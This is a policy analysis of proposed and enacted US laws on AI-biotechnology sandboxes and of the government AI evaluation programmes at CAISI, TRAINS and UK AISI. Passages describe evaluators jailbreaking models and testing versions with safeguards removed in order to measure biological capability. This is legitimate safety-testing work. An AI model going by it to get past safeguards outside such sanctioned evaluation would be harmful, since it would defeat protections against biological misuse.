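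The Under Secretary would have managed and overseen the sandbox, coordinated the parts of the department involved, chosen the projects and arranged their partnerships. The bill did not provide for an outside overseer.

Under the bill, eligible projects had to be at least partly funded by the Department of Defense and have a proof of concept or similar sign of early success. They also had to involve a model, technology or product that combined AI with biotechnology and had a potential defence use. The bill's examples included medical countermeasures, military materials, and analysis of how biology could supply parts of the military's supply chain, including through biomanufacturing (using living cells to make materials).

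These conditions would have excluded many of the systems that worry biosecurity specialists. A company with a powerful chatbot but no defence-funded biology project would have been ineligible. The bill also covered only AI models "trained on biological data", without defining the phrase. Biological design tools clearly fit, and a general language model might too because its training text includes biology papers, though that reading seems strained.

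**Laboratories.** The sandbox was to be made of computers, so any wet-lab work would have happened elsewhere. The Under Secretary would have arranged for project teams to work with the department's laboratories and with university laboratories that the department funded. These laboratories could run biological experiments and check a model's predictions. The Under Secretary would also have had to create streamlined processes for laboratories, military organisations and companies to work together. The plan would have covered any agreements they needed on intellectual property, funding and the transfer of materials.

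The bill would have required the Under Secretary to send the plan to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and brief them on it within a year of enactment. It set no date for building or opening the sandbox.

The words "misuse", "threat", "risk" and "red-team" do not appear in H.R. 9626. But another part of the same House subcommittee's May text, Section 219, would have had the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, test technologies under "operationally relevant threat scenarios and conditions". Section 219 was about equipment for fighting wars, so the comparison is limited, but it makes it less likely that the omission from the sandbox plan was only drafting style.

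H.R. 9626 would have allowed tests for misuse without requiring them. "Testing of artificial intelligence models trained on biological data" is broad enough to include measuring whether a design tool could produce something dangerous. A cautious Under Secretary might have added such tests to the plan, but would have been free to leave them out. Even with those tests, the sandbox would have examined only models from projects chosen for their military promise, and the bill did not require evaluators to be independent of the models' developers.

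### What Congress enacted

House and Senate negotiators released the final defence bill on 7 December 2024, and President Biden signed it on 23 December. The sandbox provision appears in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024). It has the same section number, title and basic structure as the Senate committee's version, including the five-year pilot and public-private partnerships.

Other parts look more like the House plan. The department may offer laboratories and computing, and its reports must cover cybersecurity and agreements on intellectual property, funding and materials. None of this was in the Senate committee's July text. Judging from the texts, the negotiators seem to have kept the Senate's pilot and added a weaker version of the House's infrastructure.

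| | H.R. 9626 (not passed) | Section 236 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write a plan for a secure computing and data environment | Run a pilot to develop and demonstrate uses of AI in biotechnology for national security |
| Deadline | Plan due one year after enactment | Pilot to start within one year of enactment, by 23 December 2025 |
| Duration | Not set | Five years from the start |
| Official responsible | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Secretary of Defense |
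| Who could take part | Projects with some defence funding and an early sign of success | Partners in one or more public-private partnerships, with no other conditions set |
| Computing | A secure environment, built from existing systems where feasible | The department "may" offer computing and data storage on a reimbursable basis |
| Laboratories | The department's own, and university laboratories it funds | The department "may" offer its own laboratories on a reimbursable basis |
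| Reports to Congress | One report and one briefing | A first report within a year, then one every other year |
| What happens afterwards | Not set | The department must explain how it could turn the pilot into an operational programme |
| Tests for misuse | None required | None required |

The word "may" permits the department to provide laboratories and computing but does not require it to. "On a reimbursable basis" means the department would recover the cost, presumably from the partners using them. A large drug company could easily absorb such a charge, but it might determine whether joining was worthwhile for a start-up.

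Under H.R. 9626, the small company that hopes to use its protein-design model to develop antiviral drugs would have needed defence funding and a proof of concept, such as a designed protein that bound to its target in the laboratory. The Under Secretary could then have selected it for secure computing and a partner laboratory, but only if the department had built the sandbox it had planned. Under section 236, the company has to become a partner in the pilot, but it doesn't need earlier defence funding or a proof of concept. As a partner, it might have to pay for any government laboratory it uses, or find its own.

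Section 236 is the stronger of the two because it requires the department to do more than write a plan, but it does not require a secure shared environment. The department could apparently comply by forming a single partnership whose members developed and demonstrated AI tools on their own computers, which might be useful but is not what most people would call a sandbox.

On 18 December, in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), NSCEB listed a public-private "sandbox" among four provisions it had secured and said the department and industry would be able to develop uses for AI and biotechnology there "securely". Section 236 itself does not use the word "sandbox", and the closest it comes to requiring security is requiring the department to assess which cybersecurity measures users need.

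In January 2024, the commission's staff used "sandbox" to mean just a partnership for developing and demonstrating uses of AI. By that definition, Congress gave the commission most of what it had asked for, and the commission's description is reasonable. But the sandbox in Khanna's bill was a secure environment, and Congress only permitted the department to provide some of its parts.

Two other provisions on the commission's list did concern threats, but Congress gave them to the intelligence agencies. One required a rapid assessment of China's biotechnology sector and its efforts to gain superiority. The other required a strategy for identifying and assessing biotechnology threats, especially weaknesses in supply chains. As in the January paper, threat work and the sandbox went to different parts of government.

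The legislative database AGORA correctly lists H.R. 9626 as defunct, because a bill expires if it has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress. That entry alone would give the false impression that the whole proposal had failed, while the commission's announcement could be misread to mean that Congress had created a secure place to test dangerous AI capabilities.

### Did the pilot begin?

It is unclear whether the Department of Defense started the pilot or sent Congress the first report by 23 December 2025, the deadline for both. Section 236 makes this hard to determine from outside government because the reports go to the congressional defence committees, and neither the department nor the committees have to publish them. The main text must be unclassified, but secret details can go in a classified annex. The lack of a public report would therefore be weak evidence that the pilot had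 not begun.

The Congressional Research Service left the pilot out of its 2026 overview of AI and biosecurity, but that is also weak evidence about the pilot's progress. The overview is mostly about the risk of misuse and how Congress might manage it, so it might not mention a programme for developing military uses of biotechnology even if that programme were well under way.

Even if the first report exists, it may contain little about results, because the department could have started the pilot on the day the report was due. It should still be useful, because the department had to assess which of its biological data the pilot could use and users' cybersecurity needs. The department also had to describe the agreements it had developed for working with partners, the demonstrations under way or planned, and the prospects for putting the technology into operational use.

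The section calls these reports "annual", but after the first one they are due by 1 December of "every other year", which most naturally means the second is due in December 2027. If the pilot started on the last permitted day, it would end in December 2030. At least a year before that, the department would have to send Congress a plan for continuing the pilot, including the projected annual cost, any extra infrastructure needed and examples of what the projects had achieved.

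A member of one of the defence committees could ask who the partners are, whether they have used the department's laboratories or computers, and what they paid. The answers would show whether the pilot resembles the facility that Khanna's bill described or is closer to an ordinary research partnership.

### What the next defence act added

The fiscal 2026 defence act takes up a related problem, which is that AI developers often cannot use biological data as researchers left them. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245* gives the department a year to develop and implement requirements for collecting and storing certain biological data so that AI and other advanced computational methods can use them. The section does not mention the section 236 pilot, change its terms or create a sandbox.

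Section 245 covers only data from research that the department funded entirely. H.R. 9626 would have admitted projects that the department funded "in whole or in part". A project that the department and a company funded jointly could therefore have entered Khanna's sandbox, but its data would fall outside section 245.

The department also has to decide which datasets qualify, and can base this on their type, size, sensitivity and how much federal money went into producing them. The requirements must include guidance on describing data quality, protection for individuals' privacy, and different levels of cybersecurity and access control. The department must allow exceptions, including for data that may affect national security. It also has to consult the armed forces' research laboratories and the companies and universities it funds, to make sure the rules are not too burdensome.

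Section 245 partly adopts another of the commission's January 2024 options. The staff had suggested a central office to make agencies collect and manage high-quality biological data, partly because researchers often cannot afford such data. The defence act instead sets rules for one department. A Senate bill, S. 4069, would address the problem more widely by directing NIST to develop standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

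Better data could help the pilot by giving its partners more to train and test their models on. But the same data could also make a design tool more capable in ways nobody intended, and section 245 does not require anyone to test the resulting models. The section's safeguards apply to the data and the people who can see it.

It is unclear whether another part of the fiscal 2026 act, or the fiscal 2027 act, changes the pilot. If neither does, the department's duties remain those in section 236 as enacted in December 2024.

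## What would a biotechnology governance sandbox do?

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed the governance sandbox in January 2026 as section 5 of their Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). NIST would use it to test biosecurity tools securely and to try out oversight methods with outside experts. Section 5 does not mention AI. The bill was still pending in November 2026 and will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

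### What section 5 would require

The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who heads NIST, a year from enactment to set up the sandbox with help from federal agencies, companies, academics and civil society. The Under Secretary would decide which ones to involve.

NIST would have to provide "secure testing of innovations or tools" developed to advance biosecurity, biosafety (the prevention of laboratory accidents) or "responsible biotechnology innovation". The bill defines none of these terms.

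NIST would also have to involve outside experts in developing and testing "appropriate levels and methods of governance", meaning how strict the rules should be and how to apply them. The goals are to keep American biotechnology competitive, strengthen national security and help the country anticipate threats. The bill does not rank these goals, which can conflict. For example, stricter checks on customers may improve security but slow companies down.

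The third duty is to conduct biological measurement research that supports technical standards. For example, two laboratories can compare their screening tools only if they agree on what counts as a correct answer.

Finally, NIST would report every year to the Secretary of Commerce on the governance work and any promising strategies it produced. The report would not have to cover tool tests or measurement research, and it would not have to go to Congress. A separate annual report to Congress would cover only the bill's DNA screening provisions.

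The sandbox might span several sites, since NIST could hire test environments from companies or arrange to use those of other agencies. NIST would then not need a high-containment laboratory of its own. But section 5 authorises no money for either option, and it sets no end date or application process.

The bill's deadlines would limit the sandbox's early influence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have 90 days to review federal biosecurity oversight and plan improvements, then another 90 days to start carrying them out, so it could be acting on its plan six months before the sandbox had to exist. The office would have to consider the strategies NIST reported, but only while carrying out a plan it had already written. The Department of Commerce's first DNA screening rules would be due the same day as the sandbox. The department would have to review them at least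 every two years, so the sandbox would have a better chance of shaping later versions.

### Which AI uses could fit?

S. 3741 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It comes closest when it notes the growing ability to design novel genetic sequences, and when it directs NIST to research and prototype "sequence-to-function models", which predict what a stretch of DNA does and in practice would probably use AI. But that work comes under the bill's DNA screening provisions, so NIST would not have to do it in the sandbox.

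An AI tool that screens DNA orders is the easiest fit for a sandbox, because its whole purpose is biosecurity. Gammack, who works for a DNA synthesis company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that better screening tools are needed. Most current systems, Gammack explains, compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. This becomes less reliable as AI helps scientists design sequences that look less like those found in nature.

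Customer-verification software and safety filters built into biological design tools would fit for the same reason. The sandbox might also admit a design tool itself as part of a trial of access rules, as with the protein-design model in the earlier example.

It is less clear whether the sandbox would cover a general chatbot, since nobody developed it to advance biosecurity. NIST could argue that measuring a chatbot's ability to help an attacker is part of testing a governance method, such as mandatory evaluation before release. The bill's goal of analysing emerging threats would support this reading. But no AI developer would have to hand over a model, and NIST already has a separate AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

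### Do supporters describe it accurately?

*Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell in the National Law Review, describes the sandbox as a place to test biosecurity tools and allow more flexible policymaking, which is close to the bill's text.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed the bill and called this part of it an "innovation hub" that would "develop, test, and deploy" solutions. The bill's text covers developing and testing, at least for methods of governance, but not deployment. NIST could report that a method worked, and other parts of government would decide whether to use it.

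The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, writing in its *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* that providers and researchers could test tools and governance strategies "without fear of immediate regulatory penalty". Section 5 of the introduced bill does not offer this protection. The year in ARI's title suggests that it may have been describing an earlier draft. The closest provision in the introduced bill is a grace period for DNA sellers that fail an audit or a red-team test, which would apply whether or not they were involved in the sandbox.

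Other supporters were more interested in the rest of the bill. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) concentrates on the 90-day review of federal oversight and does not mention the sandbox.

### How does it differ from a regulatory sandbox?

Regulatory sandboxes became popular in finance after Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. They can give companies narrower relief than the full exemption in Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, as Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act does.

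Article 57 requires EU member states to set up sandboxes where companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time before putting them on the market. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, which then supervises the work and advises on what the law requires. The authority can suspend the tests if they reveal serious risks that the company cannot adequately reduce.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the work and its results. The company can use the report to help show that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must count it in the company's favour. If the company has kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities must not fine it for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to other people.

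| | Section 5 of S. 3741 | Article 57 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on trial | Biosecurity tools and methods of governance | AI systems not yet on the market |
| Agreed plan for each participant | Not required | Required |
| Supervision | NIST runs the sandbox, but the bill sets no procedure for supervising participants | The national authority supervises and can suspend tests |
| What a participant leaves with | Nothing specified | An exit report that can help show compliance |
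| Fines | No protection | No fines under the Act for companies that follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Liability for harm to others | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Under S. 3741, a DNA seller that broke the new screening rules could owe statutory damages of up to $750,000 (or $500,000 for an individual). Without protection from these penalties, a seller might hesitate to replace its existing screening with an experimental tool, even if the new tool seemed better.

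Even so, there is a good reason to leave out the protection from penalties. If an experimental tool wrongly approved a dangerous order, someone could receive the DNA, and excusing the seller would not get it back. Sellers can avoid most of this risk by testing a new tool on copies of orders while their existing system makes the real decisions, and they would not need a waiver for that kind of trial.

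The European Commission has also included DNA screening in a proposed EU biotechnology law, according to ARI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening so they can keep selling to American customers. If so, a standard that NIST had refined in the sandbox could be used well outside the United States.

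### An AI screening tool goes through the sandbox

Suppose a start-up has built an AI tool that predicts what the DNA sequences customers order would do and flags the worrying ones. NIST agrees to test it. The company sends in the software, and NIST runs it in a secure environment on 10,000 harmless past orders and 100 sequences that experts consider dangerous. The test uses only computer records, so nobody makes any DNA. NIST gives the company the tool's scores but not the dangerous sequences it missed, because a list of them would be an information hazard.

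The new tool catches 97 of the 100 dangerous sequences, while a standard tool catches 90. With only 100 sequences, chance could explain part of this difference. The new tool also raises more false alarms. It flags 500 of the harmless orders (5%), compared with 200 (2%) for the standard tool.

False alarms matter because nearly all real orders are harmless. With the new tool, a seller with 100,000 orders a year would have to review about 5,000 false alarms, up from 2,000. If each review took half an hour, the seller's staff would spend 2,500 hours a year on them instead of 1,000.

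A governance sandbox could go beyond testing the software and also examine the rules for using it. S. 3741 would let sellers offer faster reviews to institutions with a good record, such as accredited universities. Suppose that 80% of the false alarms come from these institutions and that a faster review takes six minutes. The seller would then spend 400 hours reviewing the 4,000 orders from these institutions and 500 hours reviewing the other 1,000. The total, 900 hours, is less than the review time the standard tool required without the faster reviews.

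The faster reviews would be worthwhile only if they still caught impostors. NIST could ask red-teamers to pose as university staff and count how many got through. It could then recommend the arrangement, change it or drop it.

The start-up would get independent results, a clearer idea of what to fix, and perhaps some influence on future standards. The results could help it find customers, since a DNA seller has little reason to trust a young company's own figures.

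A tool tested in the sandbox would not get a licence or a certificate. The bill's compliance checks apply to companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, so a seller using the tool would still have to pass its own audits and red-team tests. Commerce would not have to approve the tool, and NIST would not have to publish the tool's test results.

The start-up might not need the sandbox to get its software tested, because another part of S. 3741 would have NIST test screening methods. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a November 2026 White House policy on DNA purchases by federally funded researchers, which also makes NIST responsible for verifying screening tools. The sandbox would add the trial of faster reviews.

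### Where the bill stands

Cotton introduced S. 3741 in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. It had gone no further by June. On 12 November, NTI was still urging Congress to pass the bill, but was aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and have to start again in committee.

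The bill has no clear matching bill in the House. The closest is H.R. 10197, which also concerns the security of DNA synthesis. It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. NTI wants the sponsors to reconcile the two bills, so their texts presumably differ. It is unclear whether the House bill includes a sandbox.

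A narrower House bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has made more progress. It would support developing standards for DNA screening. The House passed it in July 2026, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. BillTrack50, a legislative database, shows that the bill reached the Senate on 21 July and would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. It too will lapse in January unless the Senate acts.

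Supporters could also try to attach the sandbox to the annual defence act, the route that produced the AI and biotechnology pilot in 2024. NSCEB has endorsed S. 3741, but the bill is not among the House proposals listed in NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*. That does not rule out an attempt to add it in the Senate.

The same list does include the SCALE Biology Act, which would create a biological measurement programme at NIST that overlaps with the sandbox's third duty. Congress could therefore authorise the measurement research through the SCALE Biology Act and the work on screening standards through H.R. 3029, without creating a place to test governance methods.

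## Which governments already test AI models for biological risk?

The United States and the United Kingdom both have government bodies that test advanced AI models for biological risk, often before the public can use them. Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on companies' cooperation. The American programme already has models with reduced safeguards and access to classified settings, both of which a capability-testing sandbox would need. A newer US executive order on testing before release concerns hacking rather than biological risk, and a new British biosecurity laboratory will start with outbreak detection and medicines rather than testing AI models.

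### CAISI's agreements with AI companies

CAISI, the AI testing body within NIST, tests models for the US government. In August 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda let it examine each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

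CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic.

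By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. NIST does not break the figure down, so some evaluations may have covered only hacking, and several may have tested the same model. At that pace, few if any can have been laboratory trials like Active Site's.

The May announcement mentions national security but not biology. However, slides that NIST (2026) presented to an advisory committee in March list cyber, chemical and biological as the domains in which CAISI assesses models for dual-use capabilities. Steph Guerra, a biologist who worked at NIST before joining RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities.

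Under the memoranda described in the slides, CAISI gets early access to models and a waiver of the company's terms of service so that its staff can "jailbreak" a model, meaning get past its safeguards. An ordinary user who tried this could lose their account. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, partly to help improve the safeguards. According to NIST, developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

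This access lets evaluators measure both a model's capability and how well its safeguards hold up. Suppose a developer gives CAISI the model it plans to release and a second version that does not refuse requests. On a set of virology questions, the second version gets 60% right, while the public version, which refuses most of them, gets 5%. The evaluators then spend a week trying to get past the public version's safeguards and raise its score to 40%. The 60% is an estimate of the model's virology capability, and the 40% suggests how much of that a persistent user could reach. The developer could strengthen the safeguards and ask CAISI to test them again before release.

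It is less clear whether the agreements cover biological design tools. Google DeepMind makes the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 as well as the Gemini language models, so its agreement could in principle cover both. But NIST's announcement refers only to "frontier AI", a term that usually means the most advanced general-purpose models.

CAISI supplements its own tests with private benchmarks, which it can access through research and data agreements with outside groups including SecureBio, RAND and METR. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations with six task groups, one of which works on chemical and biological security, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026).

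One of these partnerships, with Scale AI, produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It covers chemistry, not biology. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and that Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

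CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which explains the extra "S" in FedScoop's headline. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new name matches that wording.

### What TRAINS adds

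CAISI has experts in measuring AI, but it relies on other agencies for knowledge of weapons and disease, through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the taskforce in November 2024 and listed chemical and biological security among its subjects, along with nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

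The taskforce's founding members included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

Members contribute staff, equipment and subject knowledge. They develop new evaluation methods together, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. They can also take part in CAISI's evaluations and comment on them. NIST says another goal is to share findings with national security agencies that can use them. A finding about a model's biological skill could therefore reach defence or intelligence officials without becoming public.

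NIST says the newer agreements with companies "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models "will be tested" there. NIST's wording allows classified tests but doesn't guarantee one for every model, and a set of ordinary biology questions would not need a classified environment.

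Classified testing partly solves the data problem that sandbox supporters describe. An evaluator with a security clearance could ask a model about real threats and compare its answers with secret government information. The developer would not have to see that information, and other agencies might not need a copy of the model. The evaluators would still have to decide how much they could tell the developer, who might need details to fix any problem they found.

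TRAINS also includes agencies with biological laboratories, but its founding notice does not mention laboratory experiments among the planned work. Having these agencies as members does not guarantee the money, staff or approval to run a trial in their laboratories. Evaluators who wanted to make and test a design tool's proteins would probably have to arrange it case by case.

### Does Executive Order 14409 cover biology?

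The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not provide for testing AI models for biological risk, at least in its published text. A month earlier, Nextgov/FCW had reported that the administration was considering government protocols for testing AI models before they went on the market, which could have included biological tests. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, is much narrower. Section 3 calls for a classified process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and the words "biology", "biological" and "chemical" appear nowhere in the order. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), likewise presents the order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

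The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work under section 3 of the order, with the Department of War acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified process and design a voluntary framework with developers. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI or TRAINS.

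In outline, the review would begin when a developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking ability with a threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer would choose together.

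The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government could have less time, because 30 days is a maximum. Thirty days would be enough for question sets and computer-based tasks, but not for repeating the eight-week Active Site trial.

A developer can also decline to take part. Section 3 of the order cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still require tests by law, as the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would.

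The order might still lead to some biological testing indirectly. The most capable general models tend to be good at both programming and biology, so a model that qualifies because of its hacking ability may also interest biosecurity specialists. The government could then ask the model biological questions too, unless the terms of access ruled this out, as the order allows. But this route may add little, because CAISI already has its own access to models from five large developers.

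A biological design tool would almost certainly fall outside the order, however dangerous its designs were, because a model that only generates protein sequences cannot break into a computer.

The framework could be broader than the order, but outsiders cannot check because the White House finalised it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order's text is therefore the best available evidence of what the framework covers, and it gives no reason to count the framework as a biosecurity programme.

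### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government relaunched its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, called the change a "reset". The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. It also covers cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

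Ten days after the relaunch, a minister told Parliament that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Evaluators can test an open-weight model, and even remove its safeguards, without the developer's permission. They need the company's help to test a closed model, especially before release or without its usual refusals.

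These announcements describe what the institute would test for, but not how. CAISI's slides similarly name the biological domain without listing any tasks. Governments have good reason to keep the questions secret, but they could disclose the type of test, the number of questions and the comparison group without revealing anything dangerous. Outsiders could then judge whether a reassuring result came from a demanding test.

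The best public sign that UK AISI gets useful access is in the companies' own documentation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. A company is unlikely to credit an outside tester with several discoveries if it gave that tester only superficial access. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities too, since its memoranda provide for sharing results in confidence. Transformer doesn't say how many of UK AISI's findings concerned biology.

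The two institutes have also agreed to share research and model testing, and in 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety. A developer might therefore face similar biological tests from both governments. Some overlap is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, but if both teams use the same questions, any flaws in those questions would affect both sets of results.

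According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story published in Spanish by El Comercio, reports a wider funding gap, with CAISI's budget of $10 million a year about an eighth of UK AISI's. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (about $160 million) for UK AISI, partly for testing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Even spread over several years, that would probably exceed CAISI's budget for the same period.

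UK AISI has more money than CAISI, but neither has direct regulatory powers. Transformer attributes UK AISI's greater influence to its links with the rest of government.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab in the same October package. The government calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation in its announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

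The companies' contributions are in kind. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The credits could be very useful to the lab's scientists, but the lab cannot use them to pay salaries or buy equipment.

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, but has said only that it will "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will provide its models and expertise.

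The government's announcement lists only two initial tasks for the lab, which are to detect emerging threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Neither involves measuring whether a model could help an attacker. Hindustan Times reported that one of the lab's two objectives is to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The announcement does describe this danger, and the lab's mission includes helping the country to "prevent" biological threats.

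The government probably expects UK AISI to keep doing that job, since it gave the institute extra money for testing at the same time. The lab might take on some misuse tests later, since details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge, according to Eastern Eye. It would then be testing products from companies whose credits and models it relied on for its other work, so it would need some protection from their influence.

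For now, the lab looks more like a development sandbox than a capability-testing one. As Khanna's bill proposed, it will bring together powerful models, biological expertise and public institutions to produce countermeasures, but it focuses mainly on public health instead of defence and has funding from the start.

The announcement does not describe any laboratory building, but the lab's public partners have facilities for physical work. These partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has a site at Porton Down. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, records more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £580 million for Porton Down. The new lab and UK AISI could use these centres to check AI-generated designs,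 but the government has not announced such an arrangement for either.

### How close do these programmes come to a sandbox?

In the United States, CAISI and TRAINS come closest to a capability-testing sandbox. A new one would repeat much of their work unless it added something, such as a permanent laboratory, a legal duty on developers to take part, or regular tests of biological design tools. Public results are also lacking, since in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

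Under the present arrangements, the small company with a protein-design model could release it without any government having tested it. CAISI could test the model if the company agreed, but its announced agreements are with much larger developers. Executive Order 14409 would not apply. The AI Biosecurity Lab might want to use the model to find antiviral drugs, as it plans to do with Basecamp Research's models, without asking what else the model could design.

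The US government can put pressure on a developer. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. But blocking a model is drastic, and it does not by itself give evaluators the access they need to test it.

| | CAISI and TRAINS (US) | Executive Order 14409 (US) | UK AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
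| Tests models for biological risk | Yes | Not in the order's text | Yes | Not among its first tasks |
| Dedicated facility | No single site announced, but agreements allow classified testing | None, only a classified process for testing hacking ability | No dedicated biological facility announced | Planned organisation, with no premises described |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Executive order setting up a voluntary framework | Government body without direct regulatory powers | Independent non-profit with government funding |
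| Power to compel access | No | No | No | None announced |
| Wet-lab capacity | Possible through member agencies | None mentioned | Unclear | Possible through public partners |
| Published results | Some, but CAISI's model reports stopped in June 2026 | None, and the framework is unpublished | Some, including findings in developers' documentation | None yet |

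## Who should run a sandbox, and who should oversee it?

In the United States, CAISI is probably the most practical host for a capability-testing sandbox, working through the Department of Energy's national laboratories. AI companies cooperate with CAISI, and the laboratories have secure facilities and far more scientists than CAISI does. But neither should be the only judge of its own work, and the American proposals do not specify who would decide what counts as a safe result or who could act on a bad one.

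### CAISI and the Department of Commerce

Developers already give CAISI early access to their models, which is its biggest advantage. They may find a standards body easier to deal with than a regulator because it cannot punish them for what it finds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, CAISI's rigorous evaluations have earned it strong credibility with industry and government, but its funding is precarious.

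The memo proposes a larger "CAISI+" that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The running cost would be about 7 to 15 times CAISI's present budget of $10 million, which leaves little room for laboratory work. Two wet-lab trials a year, as METR suggests, would cost about $3.8 million at the price of the Active Site trial, more than a third of the present budget.

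CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and its own secure computing facility, but the memo does not propose a biological laboratory. It also leaves open whether developers should have to take part. The White House would first study whether existing laws let the government demand access to models, then tell Congress what powers were missing. The Federation of American Scientists notes that members of both chambers have introduced legislation to give CAISI a statutory basis, but the plan in the memo is not a bill.

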